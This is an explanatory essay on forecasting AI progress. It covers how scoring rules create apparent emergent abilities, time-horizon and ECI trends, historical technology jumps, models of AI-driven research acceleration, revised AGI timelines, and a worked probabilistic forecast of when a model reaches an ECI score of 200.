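Researchers had earlier disputed whether apparent leaps in AI were real. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems below about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and scores rose abruptly at that size.

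Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often produced the leap. Many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all L symbols right is p^L. For an answer of ten symbols, this gives:

| Accuracy per symbol | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
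| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column alone shows almost no change and then a sudden rise, although the model was improving all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many symbols were wrong in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the improvement was smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two strict scoring rules. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them strictly.

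Their argument explains many of the leaps, but the leaps still matter. An accountant needs every digit of a sum to be right, so a program whose accuracy on each digit improves smoothly can still cross a threshold and suddenly become useful. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their general error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. The dispute was about what happens as models get larger, and did not directly concern how fast AI improves from year to year.

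The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model fails each one with a small probability q. The model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/q steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete at that success rate. That length is about 69 steps with an error rate of 1%, and about 138 with 0.5%. Under these simple assumptions, time horizons grow exponentially if the error rate falls by a steady percentage. A model could seem to leap from tasks that take hours to tasks that take days after its error rate had halved a few times.

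### Work that a computer can't check

Programs can check a proof, a numerical answer or a piece of code, so such tasks are easy to score and well suited to reinforcement learning. Companies have trained hardest on the skills that are easiest to measure. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that other abilities may not have speeded up as much.

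METR's November update included some less tidy tasks. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weak performance on open-ended tasks. These results show that models are worse at judgement than at coding, but not that their judgement is improving slowly, since low scores can rise as fast as high ones.

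*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from ECI scores puts the 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Starting from Mythos's three hours in April and doubling every 129 days gives about seven hours by September. That is still some 35 times OpenAI's figure, so the extrapolation can't explain most of the gap.

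Tasks that nobody could complete as written may partly explain why OpenAI's 80% time horizon was so short. OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its 50% time horizon was therefore probably between two and three hours, more than ten times its 80% figure. METR's 50% and 80% figures for Mythos differ only about fivefold. If unclear instructions or missing data make more than a fifth of a company's tasks impossible, no model can complete 80% of them. Naam considers this objection and still finds the charts badly misleading.

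Progress could be equally fast on real work and on benchmarks, even with a constant gap between them. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% seven months later, nearly tripling the odds of success. Both improvements are rapid by ordinary standards, but figures from part of one year are too little to tell whether progress on this kind of work has speeded up since 2024.

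## What do these cases imply for forecasting AI, and how can a forecast allow for a jump?

Past technologies give a forecaster some reason to doubt that AI's general abilities will leap far ahead of their trend, but much less reason to doubt that the rate of progress will change again, as it did in 2024. A forecast can allow for both by weighting several possible rates and adding small chances of a jump and of a stall. In the example below, changing the weights on the rates moves the forecast date by up to a year, while tripling the chance of a jump moves it by three weeks.

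### From past technologies to AI

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues against expecting a large jump in AI. It cites AI Impacts data that large jumps are rare among technologies in general. They are rarer still where many people already work to improve the thing measured, and thousands of people, with billions of dollars a year, now work to improve AI's general abilities. The paper adds that researchers try the easiest ideas first, so an idea big enough to cause a leap gets harder to find as a field matures.

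The first step is sound for jumps of a century or more, which happen in roughly one in a thousand technologies each year. But AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, and even a three-year jump would matter a lot to anyone planning for AI. Nobody has counted how often jumps of that size occur.

AI Impacts' count partly supports the second step, since jumps were several times as common in features such as a ship's size as in other measures. But there are serious exceptions. Shipping companies competed for decades to cross the Atlantic fastest, and their liners improved, yet the crossing by aeroplane was still a 351-year jump.

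The DeepMind researchers accept that their argument may not hold if the way people build AI changes enough. They assume that today's approach, which trains ever larger systems on more data and computing power, will continue for the foreseeable future. Their historical argument therefore depends on a forecast about AI research, which we can't get from the history of ships and explosives. Even within today's approach, a new training method can start above the old trend. Reasoning models started above it by a few months' worth of progress.

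AI research provides direct evidence on the third step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews attempts to predict the scores of large models from smaller ones. In one study, researchers used only a twentieth of the larger model's computing power to predict its average error rate across 17 tasks to within a percentage point. In another, predictions of scores on two broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power were off by as much as 20 points, enough to separate a mediocre model from a good one.

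Performance on single tasks is less predictable. The DeepMind researchers searched the literature for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and found only a few. GPT-3 did it on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a test designed to trip up language models. Each step increased training compute about tenfold, so the rise might have looked much less abrupt to a forecaster who had seen models of intermediate size.

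The researchers find threshold effects the most convincing reason to expect a jump. For instance, AI might at some point become coherent enough to carry out long plans that had always failed before. They still expect little from such thresholds, because other technologies have them too and rarely jump. But four of the ten events behind the largest clear jumps were Atlantic crossings by aircraft, missiles or telegraph, so jumps are far more common than average when a new method first becomes able to do a whole task. A forecaster who measures AI by the number of jobs it can do with no human help should therefore expect jumps, even while the underlying ability improves smoothly.

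The choice of reference class can also change a forecast greatly. In 2021 Tom Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, using only reference classes such as other ambitious research goals and deliberately ignoring how anyone might build it. Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power such a system would need, had earlier put the chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution at 15% by 2036. Two years after that estimate, she put it at 15% by 2030. The definitions differ, but most of the gap between such forecasts comes from which facts the forecaster uses.

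### Why AI might be different

Some critics reject the comparison with other technologies because AI, unlike ships, might design its own successors. I. J. Good made this point in 1959. He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought there might be little warning, because a machine might be of no real use until it was close to the critical size.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later listed five reasons why AI might improve very abruptly. One advance can make others possible (cascades), and a process can feed its output back into itself, as a chain reaction does (cycles). A single idea can make many problems solvable (insight), and an AI can improve its own methods of improvement (recursion). The fifth reason is unknown unknowns. Katja Grace examined arguments that AI is fundamentally unlike other technologies and did not find them compelling, though she did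 not think she had refuted them.

Economists have a simple model of such a loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, so I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

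Whether growth in A speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if r is above 1, which makes growth hyperbolic, and more time if r is below 1. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite in less than eight times the length of the first doubling. If r is 0.83 instead, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the one before.

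The second value, r = 0.83, comes from a study of decades of computer chess. Its standard error is 0.15, so a value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In computer vision and three other fields, the median estimates were above 1, but the data were too poor to rule out lower values. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the model also leaves out two important factors. Omitting the experiments that research needs makes it too optimistic about growth, and omitting the computers that companies keep buying makes it too cautious.

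We therefore can't tell from the evidence whether the loop would speed up or die down. AI researchers also seem unsure. In the AI Impacts surveys, their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Smooth by effort, abrupt by date

The DeepMind researchers accept most of Yudkowsky's case but deny that it implies a sudden jump in general abilities relative to computing power, data and research effort. They expect abilities to rise smoothly with these inputs, but make no assumption about how fast abilities rise from year to year. If AI takes over research, research effort may grow suddenly. Abilities would then rise abruptly over time, even though they still rose smoothly with effort.

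Suppose AI improves by one step each time total research effort doubles, and effort doubles once a year. After two years, AI has improved by two steps. AI then begins to do the research, and the next four doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks. AI therefore improves by four more steps in just over eleven months. Each step still takes one doubling of effort, so a chart of steps against doublings stays a straight line.

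This matters for safety work because a company that measures progress in steps rather than months can test its precautions at each step and plan for the next few. The researchers say they can tolerate some surprises if these are not too large, frequent or general, and that safety work would need a great deal of help from AI to keep up.

Even if ability rises smoothly with effort, a forecaster who wants a date must still predict effort, and the amount of useful research that AI does inside a company is among the hardest things for outsiders to measure. The argument also risks being circular, because after any sudden advance a defender of smooth progress could say that effort must have risen, and nobody could show otherwise without an independent measure of effort.

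### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has tried to forecast this loop in detail, and its errors have gone in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its 2025 scenario was too fast. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

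The dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group's dates moved only slightly earlier, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described its members as somewhat more confident than before.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They took the report to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. METR didn't give that figure, but its numbers imply a similar one. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added about 0.7 to the old rate of 1. Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large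 by November 2026. The group estimated that the real speed-up was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. The scenario's original assumption, which the group had weakened in December because the scenario was too fast, may have been nearly right.

All of the update's authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

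| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
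| Extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because several use the same few measurements from one company. When the group also required its model to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. The estimate of 1.7, which Kokotajlo's model failed to predict, could also turn out to be wrong. When METR included every developer's models, it found that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.3 times.

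### How much work is AI doing?

We can check the 1.7 by asking how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to produce it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this calculation for a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from training compute and better software, and METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute's contribution stays at 0.5, doubling the total from 1 to 2 requires software's contribution to triple from 0.5 to 1.5. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

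Better software needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experiments stay on trend, software that improves two or three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labour, because labour's contribution grows only as its square root. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast.

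In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts a similar calculation after earlier endorsing it. Extra researchers get in each other's way, so making researchers seven times as fast could be worth having 49 times as many. If it is, and AI really made Anthropic's researchers even seven times as fast, the company should be willing to dismiss 98% of them before giving up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree to that trade.

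OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the question covered only the improvement over it. But 1.3 is so far below twelve that at least one group of researchers is likely to be misjudging its own productivity, unless AI helps much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

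Tadepalli suggests that extra computing power for experiments could also explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but it did not rule out this one, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic had twice as much for experiments as the old trend implied, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, a factor of about 1.5 would remain to be explained. As further evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive, Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals' public models, although outsiders thought it had weaker AI to do its research with.

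Another argument is that the faster progress since 2024 was bound to be temporary. Companies at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, written when time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's October figures showed no clear slowdown, but the prediction covers another year.

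*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but adds that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move such dates dramatically.

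The disagreement is mostly about how much of a speed-up came from each cause, which affects what to expect next. If better AI caused it, progress should keep accelerating as AI improves. But if the cause was extra computing power for experiments, progress will speed up further only if Anthropic can keep adding computers faster than before.

### When would people notice?

Forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what it will change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a person can accept the direction of all three while rejecting the speed.

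METR's report is relevant only to the first claim. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually say AI will lack data and practice outside AI research, and a company's speed at AI research can't show whether they are right.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) dispute the speed in the third claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. In their example from medicine, clinical trials still take years even if AI finds promising drugs much faster. They treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers.

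*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, set out the underlying view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained most of the benefit of electricity only in the 1920s, after their owners had replaced the one big engine in each building with a motor on each machine and rearranged the work to suit.

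This is also an argument from history, and it faces the same objection as the argument against jumps. The delay it predicts depends on which technology the forecaster picks, and is forty years for electricity but much shorter for the mobile phone. The argument is probably weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its own models and its staff are already keen to use them. Slow adoption therefore delays AI's effect on AI research less than its effect on hospitals.

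Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, because a single round measures AI's current ability but not how fast it is improving.

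The record of past forecasts supports forecasting a technology's effects separately from the technology itself. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and found that most of its technical predictions had held up, while most of its political and cultural ones had not. Forecasters had done well on technology largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, and there is no such line to extend for an election or a new law.

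### A worked forecast

Suppose the best model in December 2026 scores 174 on the ECI, 20 points above the record of November 2025, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 200. That is another 26 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The threshold is only an illustration, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

Three rates of progress are plausible:

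| Points a year | What it assumes | Wait for 26 points | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Progress falls back to its pace before April 2024 | 3.3 years | March 2030 |
| 15.5 | Progress continues at the pace measured after that | 1.7 years | August 2028 |
| 22 | METR's 1.4-fold speed-up holds for all developers | 1.2 years | February 2028 |

The forecaster should work out the wait at each of the three rates before combining the waits, which average 2.0 years. Averaging the rates first gives about 15 points a year and a wait of 1.7 years. This figure is lower because a rate below the average lengthens the wait by more than a rate equally far above the average shortens it.

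The next step is to weight the possibilities. The middle rate gets 45%, because it fitted the record well for nearly two years. The fast rate gets 25%, because it relies mainly on a measurement at one company. The slow rate gets 20%.

The remaining 10% is split between a jump and a stall. A jump straight past 200 within the next year gets only 3%, because it would be more than four times the largest step in the record since GPT-4. But the rate of one in a thousand for century-long jumps would be too low, because this jump would equal less than two years' progress at the middle rate, far too little for AI Impacts to have counted. A stall that keeps AI below 200 for at least ten years gets 7%. Governments might restrict training, for example, or investors might stop paying for it, much as Congress stopped paying for Moon landings. All five weights are judgements, and another forecaster could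 reasonably choose others.

The waits need some spread too, because companies release models irregularly and the measured rates are uncertain. Let each wait be up to 25% shorter or longer than in the table, with every length in that range equally likely. The chance of reaching 200 is then:

| Time from December 2026 | Chance that a model has reached 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% |
| 18 months | 41% |
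| 2 years | 68% |
| 3 years | 80% |
| 4 years | 92% |

The median date is August 2028, and the forecaster can give an 80% range from December 2027 to September 2030. Other weights change the result as follows:

| Weights | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | December 2027 | August 2028 | September 2030 |
| Slow rate 50%, middle 30%, fast 10% | March 2028 | August 2029 | November 2030 |
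| Slow rate 5%, middle 25%, fast 60% | November 2027 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Jump 9% instead of 3% | November 2027 | July 2028 | September 2030 |
| Stall 21% instead of 7% | January 2028 | October 2028 | Never |

In the last two rows, the three rates split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Moving probability between the rates shifts the median by up to a year, while tripling the chance of a jump brings it forward by only three weeks. The jump matters more to someone who has to be ready for the worst case, because it raises the chance of reaching 200 within a year from 8% to 13%. The stall matters most at the late end of the forecast, because once its probability exceeds 10%, the forecaster can't be 90% sure of reaching 200 by any date.

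Changes of slope also deserve more attention because they are more common than jumps. The ECI has had one clear change of slope since 2022, and perhaps a second, but nothing close to a jump of ten years. A change of slope can also soon outweigh a small jump. Growth of 22 points a year instead of 15.5 adds about 3.8 extra points in seven months, which is more than the 3.7 points by which OpenAI's o1 beat the old trend.

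The same method, applied to past data, shows how late a forecast can be if it ignores a change of slope. In April 2024 the record stood at about 127 and had been rising by 8.3 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected a score of 150 at the end of 2026. GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, 16 months after the forecast instead of 33. If the forecaster had allowed even a 20% chance that the rate would double, the forecast would have included a date close to the right one, though the median would still have been late.

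The example leaves out a rate that keeps rising, which is the possibility that most worries Cotra and the AI Futures Project. A rising rate makes little difference for a threshold as near as 200. If progress starts at 22 points a year and the rate doubles every year, a model reaches 200 in about ten months instead of fourteen. Reaching 300 takes 5.7 years at a constant 22 points a year, 2.3 years if that rate doubles annually, and nearly 16 years at a constant 8 points a year. Forecasters who agree closely about the next year can therefore disagree by more than a decade about a distant threshold, even if none of them expects a jump.
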